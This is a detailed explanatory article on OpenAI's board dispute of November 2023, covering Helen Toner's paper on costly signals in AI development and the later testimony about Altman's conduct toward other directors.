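# The New York Times report on OpenAI's divided board and the dispute over Helen Toner's paper

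## The New York Times report of 21 November 2023 and the events behind it

On 21 November 2023, The New York Times published "Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding" ("the report"), by Cade Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac. The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. The reporters wrote that Altman and the directors had been at odds for more than a year, and that he had moved to push out one director, Helen Toner, over a research paper she had co-written. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked, had published the paper, "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals", in October. Altman thought it criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021.

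The report drew attention largely because the directors had given their reason for the firing in one sentence, without an example, and said almost nothing afterwards. In a blog entry that reuses the report's headline, *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the software developer Simon Willison called the report the first reporting he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation as to what happened".

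### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that they had also considered a government project but saw no realistic way to fund it. They rejected an ordinary venture-backed start-up because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to hold a superintelligent system. They set out to raise $1 billion. Training large language models costs more than that, and in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. By 2023 it had a $13 billion investment deal with Microsoft.

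The subsidiary stayed under the nonprofit's control, which was central to the events of November 2023. The nonprofit's directors (the "nonprofit board") oversaw the whole enterprise and could dismiss its chief executive. They owed their duty to the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. The company's website named humanity, "not OpenAI investors", as the nonprofit's principal beneficiary, a line the Times reporters cited. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a later campaign over plans to restructure OpenAI, treats this as a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Bret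 Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the for-profit and holds a stake in it worth about $130 billion.

Six people sat on the nonprofit board at the start of November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, the "independent directors", were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Toner. Newton notes that Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to get the most good out of each charitable dollar and had funded early research into the long-term dangers of AI. The board had not replaced three directors who had left earlier in 2023: the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis of the brain-implant company Neuralink, and the former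 congressman Will Hurd.

Those departures changed the arithmetic. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, with no notice and no formal meeting. With six seats that meant four votes, so the independent directors could do nothing without one of the three insiders, and Altman was safe as long as Brockman and Sutskever stood by him. (On the day of the firing OpenAI (2023) described the board as having an independent majority. That was true of the four directors who remained, three to one, but not of the six who had sat until then.)

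The board also had few ways to express displeasure short of firing Altman. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) argued in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that its only real powers were to hire and fire the chief executive and to choose new directors. Readers of the post disputed this. One asked why the four directors could not have called a meeting of all six and put their complaints to Altman before voting, and another asked why they had not filled the empty seats with allies.

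### From 17 to 21 November

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Grand Prix. According to the report, Sutskever, who had worked with him for eight years, read him a statement. The announcement that followed referred to a "deliberative review process" and said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours.

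Company leaders then gave several explanations that were hard to reconcile. Sutskever told an all-hands meeting that the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity, which some employees took as a hint about safety. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who also denied that a specific disagreement over safety was the reason. Newton, writing before the report appeared, thought these statements together all but exonerated Altman. According to Mowshowitz, Shear could not get a full explanation from the directors and threatened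 to leave if they did not give him one.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. The same day OpenAI employees circulated a letter telling the board to resign and bring both men back, and warning that they would otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. CNN's Brian Fung reported more than 500 signatures in *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, and the number rose to 745 of about 770 staff. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions". The employees accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of failing to back up their claim about Altman's candour. They also wrote that the directors had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", a remark the Times reporters traced to Toner.

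The independent directors held out for one more day. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), they were ready to test whether employees would quit, while venture investors looked into legal action to force a reversal. Late on Tuesday 21 November in California, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return. It was already Wednesday in New York, which is why accounts differ on the date. The post, which appears in 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*, named three directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only old board member to keep a seat.

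Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not rejoin the board. The following week, in messages to staff titled *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer and that the new directors would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the settlement and wrote that he had no ill will towards Sutskever.

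### What the reporters claimed, and on what evidence

Metz, Mickle and Isaac first published the report before Altman returned to OpenAI. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, a short summary from that day, describes staff as still pledging to join him at Microsoft. The Times later updated its report to cover his return and the new board.

| Claim in the report | Evidence the reporters gave |
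| --- | --- |
| Altman and the board had quarrelled for over a year; Sutskever doubted Altman's honesty with directors, and some directors thought he put growth ahead of safety | The reporters' opening summary |
| Altman reprimanded Toner over the paper and considered it dangerous to the company | An email from Altman to colleagues, which the Times viewed |
| Toner defended the paper as academic work | No separate source; the passage sits inside the account of the email |
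| Senior OpenAI leaders, Sutskever among them, discussed whether to remove Toner | One unnamed person involved in the conversations |
| Sutskever then sided with the other directors against Altman | Two unnamed people familiar with the board's deliberations |
| The directors could not agree on who should fill a vacant seat | The same two people |
| Researchers who left to found Anthropic had first asked the board to remove Altman, in 2021 | Three unnamed people; Anthropic denied it in a statement |
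| Toner told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission | Three unnamed people who were on the call |

Altman's email is the best evidence. He wrote it himself before he was fired, for colleagues rather than the press, and the reporters quoted it directly. It establishes that he rebuked Toner and took the matter seriously. But it is one party's account of a disagreement, and the quoted passages don't show him asking for her removal. The reporters had only one source for that, a person who described a discussion among senior leaders. The report's opening claim that Altman made a move to push Toner out is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence given later in the report. Other journalists found more support for the claim within weeks.

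Most of the remaining claims depend on people whom the reporters described only by how close they were to events. "Familiar with the board's deliberations" could describe a director, an executive, or a lawyer or friend of either. The sources' identities matter more than usual here because the two camps were still bargaining over the company when the reporters made their calls, and each had reason to spread its own version. The account of the dispute over vacancies seems least dependent on these sources, since anyone could see that three board seats had been empty for months.

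The Times quotes few of the people involved directly. Altman's words come from the email and Sutskever's from his public apology. Only Anthropic answered an allegation on the record. The Times paraphrases Toner's defence of the paper. She was not giving interviews at the time, and declined to comment when Newton emailed her that weekend. The article barely mentions D'Angelo and McCauley, who cast two of the four votes.

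The reporters described the reprimand first, then the talk of removing Toner, then Sutskever's change of sides "shortly after". Readers can easily infer from this order that the paper caused the firing, though the reporters never wrote that it did. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that the Times "tacitly implies" that the paper set everything off, and that Mowshowitz had based his argument on that implication.

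### How others retold it

Willison's short entry on the report mentions the 2021 episode and the year of fighting over who should replace departed directors, but not the paper. The Daily Beast's headline and one-paragraph summary are entirely about Altman and Toner, and omit the vacancies and the older complaints about candour.

Other short versions did the same and also changed some details. In *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, a piece for Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai repeated the point that trouble had been building for a long time but wrote that the conflict with Toner "seems to have been the main catalyst". She wrote that Altman raised the question of removing Toner, while the Times reporters had described a discussion among senior leaders. She also described the federal investigation that Altman mentioned in his email as one into a data breach, although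 the Times had reported that it concerned the data OpenAI used to build its technology.

Mowshowitz took the episode more seriously than anyone, though he thought the paper "a trifle", so obscure that he could not remember having seen it. He thought the dispute was about control of the board. On this reading, Altman used the paper to try to remove Toner so that he could reshape the board to his liking, and the directors fired him before he could. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the same argument in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted on 22 November. Without Toner, the board would have five directors. If Sutskever voted with Altman and Brockman, as Altman had reason to expect, they would have three votes to two, enough to appoint a friendly replacement and then others.

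The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a few pages in a think-tank paper could matter so much to people who had barely noticed them. It cannot establish Altman's motive. Mowshowitz called the move against Toner a "smoking gun", but he conceded in the same post that no outsider knew what combination of factors had driven the board.

By the end of the month, the dispute over the paper had become one of the standard explanations for the firing. Mathew Ingram, in the Columbia Journalism Review, discussed it alongside a rival theory from Reuters, which had linked the firing to an OpenAI research advance code-named Q*. Several sources had already cast doubt on the Q* theory. Ingram treated the clash with Toner as part of a wider conflict between cautious and fast development of AI. He also described the paper as a study of the potential risks of AI research, though it is actually about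 how governments and companies can make their intentions believable.

Longer accounts tended to give the paper less weight. A Bloomberg article, published in The Star on 11 December as *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), reported that the real damage came from what Altman told individual directors about one another's views after the paper appeared. Profiles of Toner kept the simpler story. The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023), which credits the technology site The Information as well as the Times, says she led the ouster after Altman tried to push her out. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI* goes further and counts Altman's criticism of the paper among the main reasons for the firing, "at least from Toner's perspective", although Toner had declined to discuss the reasons in detail.

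She did discuss them in May 2024, in a podcast interview excerpted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*. The paper came last in her list of examples, after three complaints about things Altman had kept from the board or misreported to it. She said she had brought it up because it had already been widely reported, and she thought it "way overplayed in the press".

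## What the October 2023 paper said about OpenAI and Anthropic

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) is mostly about governments. It covers how policymakers can show what they intend to do with artificial intelligence and how they can judge what others intend. Promises to be careful are hard to trust, because a government that means to leave targeting decisions to software has good reason to deny it, and a company that means to skip safety tests has good reason to claim it runs them. The authors worried that countries and companies rushing to deploy AI would misread one another, and that states might end up in a conflict they didn't intend as a result.

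As a remedy, they proposed costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down or failed to deliver. The idea comes from older work on how states make threats and promises believable. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (May 2023) had already applied signalling to AI companies. It treats companies' visible outputs and outsiders' calls for accountability as signals that change how everyone in the industry behaves.

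### The four mechanisms and the three case studies

The authors distinguished four kinds of costly signal by when the sender pays and whether later conduct can change the bill.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if they break the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to get it back | Large investments in testing facilities |
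| Installment costs | In the future, whatever else they do | Long-term use of tools that account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but good conduct can offset it over time | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

The paper illustrates tying hands with a hypothetical chief executive who publicly guarantees customers' privacy. If the company breaks the promise, its brand suffers and the board may discipline the chief executive. The general definition of a costly signal fits tying hands best, because with a sunk cost the sender bears the loss whether or not they keep their word.

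The first of the three case studies covers military AI, where one suggested signal is a public commitment to keep a human involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. The second covers "democratic AI", the attempt to build human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. The authors warned that American statements of principle in this area could strain relations with partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Only the third, on how companies develop and release large language models, deals with OpenAI and Anthropic.

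### Why a cost makes a signal believable

Giving something up makes a signal more believable only if a bluffing sender would lose more than a sincere one. The following numbers are illustrative and are not in the paper.

Two hypothetical companies each have a chatbot that would earn $10 million a month. The careful company would test it for four months before release, while the careless company would release it today. Both consider a six-month delay to show that they take safety seriously. The delay would lose the careful company $20 million in sales, because it adds only two months to the planned testing, and would lose the careless company $60 million. Whether either goes ahead depends on the customers, recruits and goodwill from regulators it would gain from being believed.

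| Value of being believed | Careful company's net result if it delays | Careless company's net result if it delays | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | −$10 million | −$50 million | Neither delays |
| $40 million | +$20 million | −$20 million | Only the careful company delays |
| $70 million | +$50 million | +$10 million | Both delay |

Outsiders can tell the two companies apart only in the middle row, where being believed is worth more than the delay costs the careful company but less than it costs the careless one. If being believed is worth $40 million, any delay between four and eight months will distinguish them. The careless company can afford to imitate a shorter delay, and a longer one costs even the careful company more than it gains.

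This assumes that outsiders learn about the delay. If there is only a one-in-four chance that they do, the expected value falls from $40 million to $10 million, and a six-month delay is a bad bargain even for the careful company.

### The system card, ChatGPT and Claude

The case study on language models compares two companies that had, in the authors' view, gone beyond public statements. For OpenAI, they chose the system card for GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. A system card is a document published with a model that describes its risks and the tests and safeguards applied. The authors credited OpenAI with spending time and money, among other costs, to release GPT-4 safely. They counted the card as tying hands, because "such a thorough, frank assessment" led people to expect the same with later models. They also counted it as a reducible cost, presumably because a company with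 a reputation for safe products can recover its spending on testing through sales.

Researchers had received GPT-4's system card well, but the authors thought it "less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety", mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. They criticized that release fairly gently. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", and its customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, which the authors presumed was why the company had not published equally detailed safety tests for ChatGPT.

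*Decoding Intentions* was harsher about the consequences. Competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a fast-track "green lane" for new products. The paper described this as "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It added that OpenAI had drawn criticism over copyright, the working conditions of its data labelers, and "jailbreaks", which let users get past a chatbot's safeguards.

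Toner and her co-authors wrote that Anthropic had taken "a different approach". They cited its tagline, "an AI safety and research company", and said that its decisions showed a commitment that "goes beyond words". Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something about as capable. They thought this showed that it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, and thought Anthropic wanted to encourage better norms in the industry, not to recoup the money through a larger market share.

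But the authors did not think Anthropic's signal had worked. The company had explained the delay "in the middle of a long, detailed document posted to the company's website", and hardly anyone had noticed. OpenAI's other actions may have drowned out its signal, while Anthropic's "may have simply failed to cut through the noise". The authors concluded that signalling about AI may be even more complicated than signalling in earlier eras.

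### Whether "critical of OpenAI, praising Anthropic" is fair

Altman's complaint describes those paragraphs accurately but incompletely. It leaves out that the authors credited OpenAI for the system card and thought Anthropic had communicated badly. The harshest phrase, about corner-cutting, describes what OpenAI's competitors did, though the authors blamed ChatGPT for prompting it. Mowshowitz thought the main criticism, that ChatGPT had set off a race, was plainly true: "To the extent it is a rebuke, it is stating facts."

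Still, the paper was more critical of OpenAI than of Anthropic. It criticised OpenAI for releasing a product that pushed others into behaviour OpenAI had itself warned against, and Anthropic only for failing to publicise something the authors admired. A regulator who read only these passages would probably trust Anthropic more.

The complaint poorly describes the paper as a whole. The executive summary and the accompanying list of twelve suggested signals name neither company. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a one-page version for policymakers, is about crisis communication, the tension between transparency and security, and exercises with allies and rivals. Gwern, in the comment that Willison reposted, called the disputed part "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read".

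Toner was also comparing two companies while sitting on the board that controlled one of them. Neither the executive summary on CSET's website nor the one-page version mentions her seat, though the full paper may have disclosed it. Disclosure would have mattered because readers would have expected any bias to favour OpenAI and might have taken the criticism more seriously. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that if a researcher can't criticise an organisation, her praise of it is worth less too. That would include what the paper said about the system card.

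### Whether the delay of Claude was a costly signal

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by spring 2022, but outsiders could not see that it was delaying the release, because a company holding a product back looks the same as a company without one. They learned of the delay only when Anthropic described it in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 strategy essay, even though the essay gave the company's motto as "show, don't tell".

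Some people in the industry may have known earlier. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demo of Claude. Someone replied that OpenAI might well have felt that pressure, but that Anthropic had still shown restraint by not rushing out a product. This is speculation, but if it is right, OpenAI, Anthropic's most important competitor, learned what Anthropic could build without learning that it was holding back.

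The label "installment cost" is also doubtful. The executive summary of "Decoding Intentions" defines an installment cost as one the sender pays in the future instead of the present, while the passage on Claude calls it a fixed cost that the sender cannot offset over time. The delay fitted both descriptions in mid-2022, when each further month would cost Anthropic that month's sales. But the delay had no audience then, and Anthropic had not publicly promised to continue it. By the time Anthropic published the essay, the sales were already lost, so for readers the delay was a sunk cost. One could even call the cost reducible, since a reputation for caution helps a company recruit staff and win cautious customers. "Decoding Intentions" rules that out because of its interpretation of Anthropic's motive.

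A delay that nobody notices can still be good evidence of what a company wants. In the numerical example, a company that expects few people to notice loses money by waiting, so if it waits anyway, it probably has some other reason, such as a sincere wish to avoid a race. But a young company might also wait because it lacks the staff or computing power to serve the public, and an outsider reading about the delay a year later can't easily tell which reason it had.

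### How Anthropic's release practice has changed

Anthropic did not stay behind the leaders for long. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that it was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post concedes that this was never a hard public commitment. A longer critique on the same forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses the company's leaders of repeatedly letting investors and staff believe that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. One commenter in *Anthropic AI made the right call* thought the Claude 3 release had violated past commitments, while another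 attributed the dispute to "an honest miscommunication". In the paper's terms, Anthropic had never tied its hands, because a private impression is much easier to abandon than a public promise.

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its public commitment, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead.

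Two months later Anthropic again held back a model, this time publicly. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for broad release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, it judged in that model's *System Card* (2026) that Opus did not push the frontier beyond its most capable model. This resembles the old "second-best" practice, except that Anthropic was comparing Opus with its own unreleased work and not a competitor's product.

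The restriction did not last. In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with Fable 5 intended for general use. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers both. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the release as proof that the earlier alarm had been overdone, and wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door".

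The Mythos delay was a much stronger signal than the Claude delay because Anthropic announced it at once and explained it at length. Anthropic delayed Mythos in 2026 because it was worried about what attackers could do with the model, whereas it had delayed Claude in 2022 to avoid speeding up a race.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in June, argued that every week of delay is now expensive because developers recover a large share of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. That ought to make a voluntary delay more convincing. But the US government has begun to influence release dates, which makes it harder to tell from a delay what a company would have done on its own. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that called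 on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Soon afterwards OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request.

*Decoding Intentions* credited OpenAI with sending a signal by publishing the GPT-4 system card, and predicted that the card would lead people to expect more of them. System cards have since become routine at Anthropic, which also publishes shorter summaries of its safety evaluations on its *Transparency Hub*. Once developers publish such cards routinely, another card does little to distinguish a careful company, though a missing one would attract attention.

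### Later work with the same four mechanisms

In December 2023 Daniels, one of the paper's authors, applied the idea to the Biden administration's executive order on AI in an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. CSET lists the piece as *Costly signaling* (2023).

In February 2026, Patell and Guest applied the same four mechanisms more ambitiously in *Demonstrating Restraint*, crediting them to a 2021 study by Quek that Imbrie and colleagues had cited. They considered a future in which the United States acquires AI so powerful that it could threaten the survival of other states. They doubted that this would prove technically possible, but a rival government might attack first if it feared this outcome. They therefore asked how the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage.

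Patell and Guest identified two difficulties that the 2023 case studies barely discuss. The first, which they called the "power shift problem", is that a promise has to hold after the sender has become far stronger, when penalties that once looked large may seem trivial. An aggressive state could act with restraint until it dominated, then break its word. Public promises are especially weak here, because American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country gains by it. The second, the "type shift problem", is that standard models treat the sender's character as fixed, but governments change hands and people in power change their minds.

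Both difficulties apply to companies, although Patell and Guest were writing about states. The delay of Claude was evidence about the people running Anthropic in 2022, when the company had no public product and little to lose, but much weaker evidence about how they would act with a leading model to sell.

Because of these problems, Patell and Guest supplemented costly signals with what they called foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it wanted to. Their nearer-term proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. They thought credible restraint would still be hard to achieve if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain such power,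 but more feasible if rivals were unsure.

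## The dispute over the paper and Toner's board seat, October and November 2023

Altman thought the paper had damaged OpenAI, and before the end of October he was trying to get Toner off the board. Much of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters that December. Sworn testimony came later, in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in February 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accuses it of abandoning the nonprofit mission he helped to fund. In 2025, lawyers deposed most of the people involved. The court unsealed parts of the depositions in January 2026, and the case went to trial that spring.

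### The call, the apology and the email

The New York Times returned to the dispute in December 2023 with a longer account based on interviews with more than 25 people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished it as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to this account, Altman called Toner and told her that the paper "could cause problems". She replied that it was merely academic but offered to write an apology to the board, and Altman accepted.

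Toner then emailed the other directors. One person told Bloomberg, whose article appeared in The Star, that she drew their attention to the research and offered to answer questions about it. The Wall Street Journal reported that she told them she wished she had phrased some things better, and that she had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider audience. The New Yorker reported that she apologised for failing to foresee how people might take the paper. These accounts are compatible, and she does not retract her criticism in any of them.

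Altman had accepted the apology but was not satisfied. Later, in the email that the Times reporters saw, he told OpenAI executives that he had reprimanded Toner and that the two of them were not "on the same page" about the damage. He added, in a line that Al-Sibai quoted, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

The damage he had in mind involved the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition regulator, which was investigating how OpenAI collected data. According to Bloomberg's source, the concern was that if a director said anything critical in public, regulators might conclude that OpenAI had deeper problems. An FTC lawyer would have learned little from the paper, since its main complaint was about how ChatGPT's release had affected competitors, but might well have wondered why an OpenAI director was making that complaint.

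### The executives' talks about removing Toner

The report's claim that senior leaders discussed removing Toner came from one unnamed person. Sutskever has since confirmed the core of that claim under oath. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him what he remembered about the paper. He recalled that it had praised Anthropic, but not what it had criticised. He said he had found it "a strange thing for her to do". When Eddy asked whether it was appropriate for a director, he said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate".

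Sutskever also testified that he had discussed the possibility of Toner being asked to leave, at least with Altman, though he could not remember the specifics. When Eddy asked whether he had supported the idea, Sutskever said, "At least at one point, I expressed support."

Sutskever's answers are better evidence than anything the Times had in 2023. He had no obvious reason to help Altman, since he had written a long memo to the independent directors arguing for Altman's dismissal. His answers also show that Altman was not alone in objecting to the paper. But they are hazy recollections from two years after the event, and they leave unclear who first suggested removing Toner and how long Sutskever supported the idea.

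By mid-November, the paper was not the only concern of OpenAI's leaders. According to The Wall Street Journal, two days before the firing they discussed their fear that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", in a Slack messaging channel that included Sutskever. One senior executive wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", meaning that it should distance itself further from the effective altruism movement. Earlier that month, a jury had convicted the movement's best-known supporter, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The Journal reported that some of the worry centred on Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. The messages it quoted do not mention removing her.

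The timing makes it unlikely that this exchange turned Sutskever against Altman, although some observers guessed that it had. The directors voted on 16 November, the day after the Slack discussion, and by then Sutskever had talked with the independent directors, collected screenshots at their request and sent them a 52-page memo.

### What Altman told the other directors

Altman could ask the board to replace Toner if he thought she had harmed the company, but the directors objected to how he went about it. He spoke to them individually, and several came to believe that he had misreported what their colleagues thought.

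The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts Charles Duhigg's report in the New Yorker that Altman had played directors against one another to force Toner out. Duhigg's source was a person familiar with the board's discussions. Bloomberg and the Times then identified McCauley as the director whose views were in question. Bloomberg reported that Altman told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go," and that she resisted the characterisation. Her denial is stronger in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser version, in which other directors asked her whether she wanted Toner removed and she said that this was "absolutely false".

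In March 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal identified Sutskever as a director who had heard the claim. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #12*, she reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave because of the paper.

A false report of McCauley's opinion could have influenced another director's vote, because removing Toner took four votes. Altman and Brockman made two, and Sutskever, if he agreed, a third. The fourth had to be D'Angelo or McCauley, since Toner was unlikely to vote against herself. If Sutskever believed McCauley was already in favour, he would think his own vote settled the matter. If D'Angelo heard the same thing and assumed Sutskever would side with Altman, he would think Toner would lose however he voted.

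Altman had proposed removing a director before, and that time he had done it openly. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, by the technology journalist Alex Heath (2026), includes extracts from Toner's deposition about an email that Altman sent to the board in April 2023. Altman wrote that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest because Quora's product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the board had already agreed that directors could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models in competition with OpenAI, and Quora trained none. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication difficulties inside the company.

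Toner persuaded Altman by phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo first, and the proposal lapsed. She testified that she later learned Altman had never really tried to resolve it, and she concluded that he and Brockman had been "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active overseer. This is her interpretation of their motives, but the events she described show why Altman might have avoided emailing the whole board again. In April the directors could see one another's answers, and the reasons for removing D'Angelo did not hold up when they questioned them.

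Toner and McCauley repeated the central allegation under oath. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial (Field and Lopatto, 2026), reports that Toner said in her deposition, which jurors watched on video, that Altman had told Sutskever another director thought Toner should resign. That director denied having said so. A lawyer asked McCauley in her deposition whether one of the incidents behind the firing was Altman's "misrepresentation about you allegedly saying Ms. Toner should obviously leave the board", and she answered yes.

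McCauley can testify directly to what she did or did not say about Toner. It is harder to establish what Altman told Sutskever, because neither she nor Toner was part of that conversation, and Sutskever did not describe it in his 2025 answers about the paper. McCauley was also agreeing with a lawyer's summary, not describing the incident in her own words. An honest misunderstanding is possible. For instance, McCauley might have criticised the paper to Altman, and he might have heard more in it than she meant. According to Bloomberg's sources, however, the directors saw the conversations as part of a pattern of manipulation.

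### Altman's side of the story

Altman has never given a detailed public account of these conversations. When Bloomberg and the Times asked OpenAI about the directors' allegation in December 2023, a spokesperson told both that it "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations", but did not say what he recalled.

In private, Altman seems to have conceded more. A person familiar with his perspective told Duhigg that he acknowledged being "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied trying to manipulate the board. Bloomberg reported that, while negotiating his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for a colleague's removal. The directors hesitated. One person said they feared that an apology for a single incident would make it look like the only reason for the firing, when they thought the problems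 went deeper.

The offer suggests that Altman thought he had done something wrong, but it doesn't prove it. He was trying to get his job back, and people in that position apologise for things they don't think they did. The description of what he would have apologised for also comes from people familiar with the talks, who may have chosen harsher words than he would have used.

Altman testified in May 2026. On the same live blog, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported him saying that during the call on 17 November the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board. In their notes on his testimony, they mention neither the paper nor McCauley. On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them.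 According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

Two former directors have repeated the allegation under oath, and Altman has rejected, in general terms, their view of his honesty. The directors' version is more likely to be right, mainly because McCauley denied making the remark when her colleagues asked her, before there was any lawsuit.

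### Whether a director may publish such a paper

Altman's objection to the paper deserves consideration apart from how he acted on it. Outsiders assume that a director knows things they do not, so even mild criticism from her can look like a warning from inside. She can also raise her concerns within the board. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post could not imagine any board, commercial or charitable, tolerating a member who criticised the organisation in public. The commenter argued that Toner sat on one of the few bodies making the important decisions about AI safety, and that in return she had to keep her criticism within it.

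Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought that even rebuking Toner was "quite bad", because suppressing debate and criticism was inconsistent with the nonprofit's mission. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, defended the paper as ordinary policy research. He told Axios that the centre gives policymakers nonpartisan evidence and starts its work without an ideology.

Murdick also pointed out that Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as something that should reassure governments. Murdick called that arrangement a costly signal in its own right. If so, Altman's response to the paper weakened that signal, because governments have less reason to trust a board's oversight of a chief executive if he can get a director removed for a few critical paragraphs.

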